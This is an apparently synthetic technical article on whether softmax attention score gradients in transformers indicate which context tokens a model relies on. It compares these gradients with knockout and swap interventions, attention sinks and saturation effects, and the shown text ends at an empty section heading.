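# Softmax attention gradients as a test of which context tokens a transformer relies on

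## Attention, in-context learning and what it means to rely on a token

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. Softmax attention gradients are derivatives that measure how fast a prediction changes when the model's attention to a particular earlier token increases or decreases slightly. Every training step already computes them as an intermediate result. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) arranges them into a map for each attention head and proposes reading the map as a sign of what the model uses. How reliable that sign is remains an open question.

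Much of the interest lies in prompts that teach a task by example, such as this one, adapted from a template of Katz and Wolf's:

```
Spain: Madrid
Italy: Rome
Canada:
```

A capable model continues with "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions capitals and the model's parameters don't change, but two worked examples, or demonstrations, are enough to specify the task. This is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term: learning a specific task from a few examples, and the general fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. Katz and Wolf's few-shot tests concern the first.

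"Ottawa" surely depends on the earlier token "Canada", but it is much less clear whether it also depends on "Madrid", "Spain" or the colons.

### How one token reaches another

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all such models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a small feedforward network to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the attention block moves information between positions. Whatever "Madrid" contributes to "Ottawa" must therefore pass through attention in at least one layer.

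An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head, every position $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are three linear projections of its current vector. The head then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The causal mask $M_{ij}$ is $0$ when $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ otherwise, which stops a position from attending to later ones. The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The softmax, the middle formula, turns a row of scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, the shares of position $i$'s attention that go to each position $j$, and these sum to one. (Usage varies: Katz and Wolf write "attention score" for the number after the softmax.) The head projects $o_i$ back to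 full width and adds it to the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the final colon yields the probabilities for the next token.

The steps above make up the forward pass. The backward pass starts from a single number, usually a loss that compares the prediction with a target, and applies the chain rule in reverse to get the derivative of that number with respect to every quantity used to compute it. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the parameters, but one can also compute them without changing the parameters. The derivatives with respect to one head's scores $s_{ij}$ form a matrix with the same triangular shape as its attention weights. This matrix is the score-gradient map, which Katz and Wolf call Reversed Attention.

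### Deleting, swapping and blocking

"Depends on" has no definite meaning until one names an intervention. Fix a number $F$ that summarises the output, say the log-probability of "Ottawa", and an intervention $I$ that changes a token $t$ or what the model computes from it. The causal reliance of the output on $t$ under $I$ is

$$\Delta_I(t) = F(\text{original run}) - F(\text{run with } I \text{ applied to } t).$$

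Deleting "Madrid" breaks the format by leaving "Spain:" with nothing after it, and shifts every later token one place earlier. Replacing it with "London" keeps the format but makes one of the two demonstrations false. Replacing the whole pair with "Japan: Tokyo" changes the words but not the task. Blocking leaves the text unchanged but prevents some position, such as the final colon, from attending to "Madrid".

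The last of these is an attention knockout. Geva and colleagues implement it by setting the mask entry $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ in every head of a layer, so that position $r$ gets nothing directly from position $c$ in that layer. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so if the other scores in the row don't change, the knockout also raises each remaining weight from $a_{rj}$ to $a_{rj}/(1-a_{rc})$. The effect also depends on which layers are blocked. On prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in a sliding window of layers (nine of GPT-2's 48, five of GPT-J's 28). The probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60% when the window lay in the middle-to-upper layers. For the rest of the prompt, the critical layers came earlier, with drops of 35 to 45%.

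A knockout alters the computation, not the input, so some of its effect may be unrelated to the blocked token's content. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each knockout with controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers.

These interventions can give different results. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models prompts with 16 demonstrations of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the same set. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. Removing the demonstrations lowered it far more for most models. The models therefore hardly relied on the labels when reliance was measured by swapping, but relied heavily on the demonstrations containing them when it was measured by deletion. The effect of a swap also depends on the replacement. When Min and colleagues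 used random English words as labels, instead of random labels from the original set, the models that predict a label from an input lost a further 5 to 16 points.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied the country–capital task in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They traced the flow of information by replacing what one position passes to another with what it would have passed on a different prompt. They first cut the model down to the connections that the task seemed to need. When they replaced what the final position received from the demonstrated capitals with what it would have received from other correct pairs, accuracy held up. When the replacements came from mismatched pairs such as "France, London", the model failed. So the output relies on "Madrid" being the correct partner for "Spain", and hardly at all on which capital it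 is. This doesn't hold for every in-context task, since mismatched pairs did little harm on one that pairs athletes with their sports.

Redundancy also makes reliance harder to measure, because testing tokens one at a time can miss their joint effect. The full model got 90% of the country–capital questions right with three demonstrations and 88% with ten, a difference that means little on 100 test questions. With ten demonstrations, deleting any one of them would presumably change almost nothing, and a token-by-token deletion test would find reliance near zero everywhere. Yet corrupting all of them at once destroys the model's ability to answer the questions.

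Blocking attention from one token to another can also miss reliance on a token, because its information can reach the final position through other tokens. Bakalova and colleagues kept only the links from each country to its capital and the links into the final position from the capitals and from the new country. Accuracy with ten demonstrations dropped from 88% to 41%. Restoring links between neighbouring demonstrations raised it to 80%. By the time the final colon attends to "Rome", the vector at "Rome" already contains information from the first line, which can still reach the final colon when its attention to "Madrid" is blocked.

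Results differ perhaps most clearly for the colons. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing the template tokens, the fixed text around the examples, from the demonstrations makes models much worse in all but a few cases. In Gemma, Bakalova and colleagues cut every connection through the separators except the last one, and accuracy on capitals fell only from 88% to 85%. The models and tasks differ, but the two findings are compatible regardless, because Bakalova and colleagues replaced what they cut with material from prompts with the same separators, which preserved the information that a template was present.

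In some prompts, it is fairly clear which tokens a gradient map should identify. In a present-to-past-tense task, Bakalova and colleagues made seven of ten demonstrations ambiguous by using verbs like "put", whose past tense looks the same. Replacing what the final position received from those seven did not lower the model's 90% accuracy. Replacing what it received from the other three with material from a wholly ambiguous prompt reduced accuracy to 2%. A gradient map that tracks this kind of reliance should single out those three.

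### Why the attention weights do not settle it

An obvious shortcut for finding which tokens a model relies on is to read the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which the forward pass already computes. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this shortcut on text classifiers and question-answering models. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, it was close to zero for one of the two classes. They also easily found alternative weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the attention fell on "waste", and moving it to "was" gave the same output.

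Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, which leaves so much freedom that finding alternatives proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They showed that on some of the datasets a model with uniform attention does about as well (an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.960 against 0.964 on news articles), so those datasets cannot be used to test whether attention explains predictions. When they used the weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation, it scored 0.905 on movie reviews with the original weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones.

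Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the adversarial weights seems right, but it doesn't justify the shortcut, because the weak correlations remain. It's less clear how far those correlations carry over to transformers. The debate mostly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, whereas GPT2-xl has 1,200 heads. Still, one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests that attention weights should be no more reliable in transformers. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the weights' agreement with gradients on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Weights are easier to interpret when the vector at each position contains information only about that position's word, but a transformer mixes information across positions at every layer.

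Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed their gradients, so they measured only how a word affects the output through the content it supplies. The score gradient instead measures the effect of changing the attention itself, so the 2019 dispute did not test it.

Attention sinks add a further difficulty in large transformers. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, observed that heads in most layers put much of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Their explanation is that the weights must sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and every later position can attend to the first tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention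 went to the marker that opens the text.

Little comes of all that weight directly. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, and Barbero and colleagues describe attending to it as an approximate no-op, a way for a head to do nothing. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, make the mismatch between large weight and small contribution the defining property of a sink. (They also review gated attention, a design that mitigates sinks, so the problem may be smaller in some newer models.)

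The sink still matters because its weight scales the rest of the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as zero and rewrites the head's output as $(1-a_{i0})$ times a weighted average of the other values, where $a_{i0}$ is the weight on the sink. If the sink holds 0.8 of the weight, blocking it makes everything else the head contributes five times as large. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a long book with a limited memory and recorded its perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. Perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens kept in memory, 5.60 with line breaks in their place, and 5,158 with the four positions dropped, so that later tokens could no longer attend to them. The model therefore relies on its first tokens more than on almost anything else if reliance is measured by blocking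 them, but barely at all if it is measured by swapping them.

### The other gradient in in-context learning

A separate line of theory holds that in-context learning is itself a kind of gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ of a regression task and a linear model $y = Wx$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes $W$ by

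$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} r_i\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = y_i - W x_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $r_i$ the linear model's error on demonstration $i$. They construct an attention layer without the softmax whose forward pass changes the prediction exactly as this step would, and show that layers trained on such tasks come to match the construction. They expect this to explain only part of what happens in full transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) takes the idea to softmax attention, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) takes up whether it holds for models trained on ordinary text.

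The gradient in this theory belongs to a hypothetical inner model trained on the demonstrations, and the transformer's forward pass carries out the gradient descent without backpropagation. A score gradient is the derivative of the real model's output with respect to a number inside it, and researchers compute it with a backward pass whether or not the theory is true. The Gemma experiments count somewhat against the theory for ordinary language tasks. The theory's constructions need attention to favour demonstrations whose input resembles the new one. Bakalova and colleagues took the keys or queries behind the final position's attention to the demonstrated answers and replaced them with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy on capitals barely changed, going from 80% to 81%.

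### The question for a gradient map

Suppose a gradient map gives each context token $t$ a number $g(t)$, and an intervention $I$ gives it a number $\Delta_I(t)$, for the same model and output $F$. For which tasks, models and interventions do $g(t)$ and $\Delta_I(t)$ rank the tokens in the same order?

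## How the gradient map of an attention head is computed

Take one head and one row of its attention, for instance the row in which the final colon after "Canada" attends to everything before it. Let $F$ be the logit of "Ottawa", the raw number the model gives this token before a last softmax turns the logits of the whole vocabulary into probabilities. The backward pass starts from $F$ and works down through the later layers. When it reaches the head's output $o_i$, it has produced the vector

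$$u_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial o_i},$$

which is the direction in which a small push to the head's output raises the logit fastest. Two more steps lead from this vector to the attention scores.

The first step goes through the weighted sum $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The sum is linear in the weights, so the derivative with respect to a weight is an inner product:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}} = u_i \cdot v_j .$$

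This is the weight gradient. It is large when the value vector at position $j$ points the same way as $u_i$, whether or not the head currently attends to that position.

The second step goes through the softmax, where no weight can move alone. Raising one score raises its own weight and takes the difference from the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = a_{ij}\,(\delta_{jk} - a_{ik}),$$

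where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then adds up the effects on every weight in the row:

$$R_{ik} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{ik}} = \sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,(\delta_{jk} - a_{ik}) = a_{ik}\,(g_{ik} - \bar g_i), \qquad \bar g_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, g_{ij}.$$

The score gradient at a position is therefore its attention weight times the difference between its weight gradient and the row's attention-weighted average gradient. Since $\bar g_i = u_i \cdot o_i$, this can be written as $R_{ik} = a_{ik}\, u_i \cdot (v_k - o_i)$. The score gradient thus depends on how the value $v_k$ at position $k$ differs from the head's current output $o_i$.

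Everything above the head enters this formula only through $u_i$, and it makes no difference how the model arrived at the scores. The formula therefore holds for any softmax head, including those in models with rotary position encodings (which rotate queries and keys according to position), although Katz and Wolf leave such encodings out of their derivation. Their matrix for a whole head, rewritten in the symbols above, is

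$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; A \odot \left( U V^{\top} - \bar g\, \mathbf{1}^{\top} \right),$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights, the rows of $U$ and $V$ are the vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, $\bar g$ is the column of row averages, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The extra factor makes it the derivative with respect to the bare product $q_i \cdot k_j$. In GPT-2 models $d_h$ is 64, so the factor divides every entry by 8 and changes no comparison within or between heads.

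Katz and Wolf call this matrix an attention map because the backward pass uses it much as the forward pass uses $A$. The forward pass multiplies $A$ by the values, while the backward pass multiplies this matrix by the keys to get the gradients of the queries, and its transpose by the queries to get the gradients of the keys. They also compare the centring and scaling of each row to the softmax's normalisation. This second similarity is weak, because the attention weights in a row are non-negative and sum to one, whereas a row of score gradients has both positive and negative entries.

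The formula is older than its use as a map. *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a faster way to compute attention on graphics processors, lists it as one line of the standard backward pass. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) also uses it, and computes the row average as the inner product of $o_i$ and $u_i$. Such fast code works block by block and never keeps the whole matrix, so researchers who want to inspect the matrix have to store it explicitly. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for a single head trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, and uses it to explain how attention develops during training.

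### Three maps from one backward pass

Researchers have used three matrices as gradient maps of attention: the weight gradients $g$, the products $a\,g$ and the score gradients $R$. All three come from the same backward pass and are easy to confuse, but they can disagree even in a row with only three positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
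| Weight gradient $g$ | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Product $a\,g$ | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Score gradient $R$ | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.27 |

The weighted average of $g$ is 1.7, so positions 1 and 2 are 0.3 above it and position 3 is 2.7 below. Position 3 receives the least attention and is nearly zero in the product map, but its score gradient has the largest magnitude.

Rewriting the score gradient as a sum of exchanges between pairs of positions shows why:

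$$R_{ik} = \sum_j a_{ik}\, a_{ij}\,(g_{ik} - g_{ij}).$$

If the score of position 1 rises, its weight grows at a rate of 0.25. Of this, 0.20 comes from position 2, whose value is equally useful, so that shift doesn't change $F$. The other 0.05 comes from position 3 and raises $F$ at a rate of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If the score of position 3 rises instead, its weight grows at a rate of only 0.09, but all of this comes from positions with more useful values, so $F$ falls at a rate of 0.09 × 3 = 0.27. Raising that score by 0.1, with the weight gradients held constant, lowers $F$ by 0.028, close to the 0.027 that the gradient predicts.

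The three maps measure different things. The weight gradient measures how $F$ responds when one attention weight increases and the others stay fixed, a change that a softmax can't produce. The product $a\,g$ is a first-order estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the position's value vector were set to zero and the attention weights stayed the same. It therefore concerns the value path, through which a token contributes content to the head's output. The score gradient measures how $F$ responds when attention shifts between positions and the value vectors stay fixed.

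A technical argument for the score gradient is that it is unaffected by a change to the model that leaves its predictions the same. GPT-2 adds the same bias vector to every value vector in a head. Because the attention weights sum to one, we could move this bias out of the values and into the bias that follows the head without changing any prediction. Every weight gradient in a row would then change by the same amount, and the products of weights and gradients would change too, but the score gradients would not. Two models that compute the same function can therefore have different $g$ and $a\,g$ maps, which makes it harder to treat those maps as a record of what the model relies on.

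The other two maps have been in use longer, however. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions and is mostly used for classification. They averaged each attention weight's gradient over 20 copies of the attention matrix, scaled from near zero up to the actual weights, then multiplied this average by the weight to get an attribution. The rows of all but the last copy sum to less than one, so a softmax can't produce those copies either. For a pair of sentences that the model judged contradictory, the connections to the separator token had large weights but small attributions. By this measure, the prediction depended most on links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

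Hao and colleagues compared their method with a head-importance score by Michel, Levy and Neubig, which is the absolute value of the sum of $a\,g$ over the whole map. The sum of $a\,g$ over one row is $\bar g_i$, which the score gradient subtracts. A head can therefore have a high importance score and an empty score-gradient map, or the reverse.

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, set negative weight gradients to zero before multiplying by attention, then averaged the result over all 144 heads of BERT. They reasoned that a token matters if it gets a lot of attention and more attention would raise the class score. Many entries had tiny weights and negative gradients, and together these outweighed the few positive ones. To test the map, they kept the 30% of tokens it ranked highest in a film review and masked the rest. The classifier's F1 score was 0.957 on the full text. With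 masking, it was 0.715 when they ranked tokens by plain weight gradients, 0.743 with the product of gradient and attention without removing negatives, 0.946 with positive weight gradients alone, and 0.949 with the full method. Dropping the negative entries helped far more than multiplying by attention. None of the variants subtracted the row average, so the experiment did not test the score gradient.

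Later work on images uses all three maps. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) explains image classifiers with the positive weight gradients, without multiplying them by attention. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe pictures in words. It ranks heads with a score built from $a\,(g - \bar g)$, draws its heatmaps from positive weight gradients, and includes the product of attention and gradient among its baselines.

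### Every row sums to zero

Each row of $R$ sums to zero, since $\sum_k a_{ik}\, g_{ik} - \bar g_i \sum_k a_{ik} = \bar g_i - \bar g_i$. The sum must be zero because raising all the scores in a row by the same amount doesn't change the softmax, and so can't change the output.

A score gradient therefore compares a token with the other tokens the head attends to. It can change when only those other tokens change, so it can't be the token's share of the influence on the answer. If position 3 in the example disappears and the weight gradients stay the same, positions 1 and 2 have weights of 5/9 and 4/9 and equal weight gradients. Both of their score gradients drop to zero because moving attention between them makes no difference, even though the head still passes on the same content from them.

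Few-shot prompts should produce this situation often. In the country–capital task, Bakalova and colleagues found that the model needs correct pairs, but that it makes little difference which correct pairs they are. A head that divided all its attention among ten interchangeable capitals would have a nearly blank row, even though the model can't do the task without them. In the past-tense task, however, the comparison would help. If a head attended to all ten demonstrations and only three showed how to form the past tense, those three should get positive entries and the seven ambiguous verbs negative ones.

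An attention sink can get a large entry in the map even if it contributes nothing. Suppose the first token is a sink with 0.8 of the weight and $g = 0$, while one useful token holds the remaining 0.2 and has $g = 2$. The row average is 0.4, so the useful token's score gradient is 0.32 and the sink's is −0.32. The two entries are equal in magnitude only because the sink holds the weight that the useful token would gain. Interchangeable demonstrations would also no longer look blank in a row with a sink, because each would get a positive entry, offset by a negative entry for the sink.

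Katz and Wolf's first example seems to be a case of this. They gave GPT2-small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target. In one of the heads with the largest maps, a newline at the start took most of the attention. The score gradients pulled the query at "of" towards the key of "tomato" and pushed it away from the key of the newline. Attention weights sum to one, so more weight on "tomato" means less on other tokens, and the push away from the newline is not evidence that its content counts against "tomato".

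They also point out that the map is sparse, with the row for "of" far stronger than the rest. Some of that sparseness follows from the architecture. In a model's last layer, only the final position's output feeds into the next-token prediction, so every other row must be exactly zero. GPT2-small has twelve layers, so this head, in layer 11, is in the last one if the count starts at zero.

### Signs, losses and confidence

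When $F$ is the logit of the answer, a positive entry means that slightly more attention to that token would raise the logit. Wahba and colleagues use the same convention. Training uses a loss, which falls as the prediction improves, so the signs are reversed and a negative entry means that slightly more attention to that token would lower the loss.

Katz and Wolf compute their maps from a loss, and their text is inconsistent about what the signs mean. The main discussion holds that positive entries draw a query and a key together. A figure caption and the appendix attribute this to negative entries. The formula supports the caption. Gradient descent changes a query by

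$$\Delta q_i = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}}\, k_k ,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, so a negative entry moves the query towards the key. Agarwal and colleagues run into the same problem of sign and solve it by defining an "advantage" with the minus sign built in, which is positive wherever more attention would reduce the loss.

A map computed from a loss also differs from the logit map in more than its sign. As Agarwal and colleagues' derivation sets out, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The backward pass is linear in the derivative it starts from, so maps for different tokens' logits can be added and subtracted. Writing $R^{(t)}$ for the map of token $t$'s logit, one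 gets

$$R^{\text{loss}} = \sum_t p_t R^{(t)} - R^{(y)} = -(1 - p_y)\left( R^{(y)} - \bar R^{(\neq y)} \right),$$

where $\bar R^{(\neq y)}$ is the average map of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

The factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks the map as the model becomes more confident of the correct answer. It is 0.5 when the answer's probability is 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Within one prompt, the factor scales every entry of every head equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But it strongly affects averages over prompts, and Katz and Wolf rank heads by the average size of their maps over a set of examples. With a cross-entropy loss, such an average gives most weight to the prompts that the model finds hard or gets wrong, which may not be the best prompts for learning how it gets the others right. The log-probability of the answer has the same problem,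 because it is the negative of this loss.

Using the plain logit removes the shrinking factor, but a token that raised every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount would have large entries in the logit map without affecting the prediction. This is because the final softmax depends only on differences between logits. Using the difference between the answer's logit and a rival's, say "Ottawa" minus "Toronto", avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the rival.

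### How the target changes the map

A gradient map needs a target answer, and different targets can give opposite maps for the same prompt, even though the attention weights stay the same. Katz and Wolf gave GPT2-xl the prompt "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of", to which the model answers "Florence". In head 8 of layer 30, the last token gives fairly high attention weights to both countries. With "Paris" as the target, the score gradient favours more attention to "France" and less to "Italy". With "Rome" or the model's own answer, "Florence", it favours "Italy" over "France". For "Florence", this head has the largest map of all 1,200 heads.

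In the formula, only $u_i$ changes from one target to the next. If the value vector at "France" contains something that raises the logits of French cities, its inner product with $u_i$ will be higher for "Paris" than for "Rome". The sign flip between targets is good evidence that the two countries' value vectors differ in a way that later layers can use to tell the cities apart. The opposite signs of the two countries' entries for a single target are much weaker evidence than they look. If a head attended only to the two countries, their entries would have to be equal and opposite, so "less attention to Italy" would give no information beyond "more attention to France".

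Katz and Wolf's other examples show the same pattern. When they changed the target for the cherry tomato prompt from "tomato" to "cherry", the same head switched to the token "Cherry". OPT-350m, a small open model from Meta, answers the city prompt with "Rome". With "Paris" as the target, the largest map among its 384 heads showed the same pattern as in GPT2-xl, with more attention to "France" and less to "Italy". On the same colour scale, the eleventh-largest map looked empty, and its head attended only to the first token. Katz and Wolf used only a handful of short prompts and selected the heads by the size of their maps. The tomato prompt is also an easy case because the target appears word for word in the text. The examples show that the maps can be readable, but Katz and Wolf didn't intervene on the highlighted tokens in them.

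Other gradient methods depend on the target too. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) differentiates with respect to the input token vectors, so it doesn't isolate attention. In one example, the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B could continue a description of a person with "liberal" or "conservative". The logit of "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and the logit of "conservative" to "the South". Neither map alone would explain why the model gives probability to both words.

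Liu and colleagues therefore also try two targets that aren't tied to a particular token. For one, they find the direction in which a small shift of the model's final vector would change the predicted distribution most, and differentiate along it. They can't directly use the gradient of the usual measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the actual input is zero for every token. The other target is the length of the final vector, which governs how sharply the prediction is peaked. When the model continued a chaotic series of numbers given in the prompt, the map for this target highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the last few values. In tests that removed tokens from the input, the two new targets outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and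 dataset. The choice of target thus seems to affect how well a map predicts the effect of removing tokens, as well as which answer the map is about.

Wahba and colleagues instead differentiate a logit computed from an intermediate layer. They get this logit by applying the model's output layer directly to the vector at that layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The map then measures only what a head has added to the prediction by that layer, not what later layers do with its output.

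### What the model used, or what training would change

Score gradients are computed for training, and Katz and Wolf mostly interpret them as training signals. They write that the tomato map does not necessarily reveal what the head is for, and describe it as a push by gradient descent to repurpose the head to recall information from "tomato". This continues the work of *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), which translated gradients into vocabulary tokens. There is also good reason to think that gradients explain what a model learns in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derived formulas for a transformer's weights from the leading terms of its early gradients, and the learned weights matched them closely. However, those gradients were averaged over a whole body of text at the start of training, while a gradient map like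 the tomato one is computed for a single prompt in a finished model.

The derivative gives the rate at which $F$ would change if someone shifted one score and let the later layers respond, which is a causal fact about the model as it is. Inferring "the model relied on this token" from "more attention here would raise this logit" is doubtful. The inference clearly fails when the target is "Paris", because the model answered "Florence", and the entry at "France" therefore describes a way to obtain an answer that the model didn't give.

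The two readings are closer when the target is the model's own answer, but they still differ. The positive entry at "Italy" means that the head could raise the logit of "Florence" by attending more to "Italy", but the model might still answer "Florence" if "Italy" were removed. If the head already gives "Italy" nearly all its attention, raising the score of "Italy" can barely increase that attention, so the gradient for that score is close to zero however much the answer depends on the token.

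Training may even push the maps towards zero. Agarwal and colleagues argue that gradient descent moves attention towards values that reduce the loss by more than the row's average. As the remaining differences even out, the score gradients vanish and the attention pattern stops changing, while the value vectors keep improving. Their experiments used one single-head layer and synthetic data. The effect is presumably weaker in a large model, which shares its parameters across billions of contexts and can't even out the differences in every row of every prompt. To the extent that it carries over, the heads that have learned a task most completely will have the faintest loss maps.

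## Where the gradient and the effect of removing a token come apart

A score gradient describes a slight change in attention, whereas a knockout removes a token from a head's attention altogether. If the rest of the model reads the head's output linearly, a short formula connects them. Write the output as $F = c + u \cdot o$, with $c$ and $u$ fixed, and drop the index of the row. The weight gradients $g_k = u \cdot v_k$ are then constants, and the head adds $\bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k$ to $F$. Knocking out token $j$ raises every other weight from $a_k$ to $a_k/(1-a_j)$, which changes the head's contribution to $(\bar g - a_j g_j)/(1-a_j)$. The output therefore falls by

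$$\Delta_j = \bar g - \frac{\bar g - a_j g_j}{1-a_j} = \frac{a_j\,(g_j - \bar g)}{1-a_j} = \frac{R_j}{1-a_j}.$$

In words, the effect of the knockout is the score gradient divided by the share of attention that the other tokens hold.

In the earlier three-position example, the weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weight gradients 2, 2 and −1, and the score gradients 0.15, 0.12 and −0.27. Dividing the score gradients by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 gives knockout effects of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, where the minus sign means that removing position 3 raises the output. Direct calculation confirms the first effect. Without position 1, the other two weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the head contributes 1.4, which is 0.3 less than the original 1.7.

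Since $1-a_j$ is positive, the gradient and the knockout effect always have the same sign in this setting, but they can rank tokens differently. The score gradient of position 3 is nearly twice that of position 1, but knocking out either one changes the output by 0.3.

The same algebra works for a group of tokens. If the tokens in a group $S$ together hold a share $a_S$ of the attention, knocking them all out lowers the output by

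$$\Delta_S = \frac{1}{1-a_S}\sum_{j \in S} R_j .$$

Removing positions 1 and 2 together lowers the head's contribution by 0.27/0.1 = 2.7, from 1.7 to −1, because only position 3 remains. The effects of removing them separately add up to only 0.5, because when one is removed, the other takes over most of the freed attention and supplies equally useful content.

These formulas are exact for one row of one head with a linear readout, but many knockouts in practice are broader. Geva and colleagues block a connection in every head of several layers at once. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, is closer to the formula because it sets scores to the most negative value only in chosen heads. Even then, later layers may respond nonlinearly to a large change, so $u$ may not stay fixed. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace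 most of the error in gradient estimates to this response in later layers. But gradients can mislead badly even when the readout is linear.

### When one token holds nearly all the attention

Suppose a head gives "Canada" 0.99 of its attention and a colon the remaining 0.01, with weight gradients of 3 and 0. The head contributes 2.97 to the output, all of it from "Canada". The score gradient of "Canada" is only 0.99 × (3 − 2.97), or about 0.03, but removing the token lowers the output by 2.97. The colon's score gradient is about −0.03, and removing it raises the output by 0.03. The map thus gives the two tokens entries of equal size, although removing "Canada" changes the output 99 times as much as removing the colon.

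The softmax is saturated here, so lowering the score of "Canada" by 1 reduces its weight only from 0.99 to 0.973, and the output by 0.05. The score must fall by about 4.6 before the two tokens share the attention equally. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) states that when a head ignores a token, the token's small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, this is also about 4.6.

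Saturation also distorts comparisons between heads. If the head divided its attention equally between "Canada" and the colon, the score gradient of "Canada" would be 0.75 and its knockout effect 1.5. The head's map would then be 25 times as strong as when it is saturated, even though its output would depend only half as much on "Canada". Anyone who ranks heads by the size of their maps, as Katz and Wolf do, may therefore overlook the most saturated heads.

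*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats the same flatness as a training problem, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token gets almost no gradient for changing that attention. This may do little harm to training if the token is the right one, but it produces a false negative in attribution, because the token gets a low score even though the output depends heavily on it.

### Recomputing the softmax

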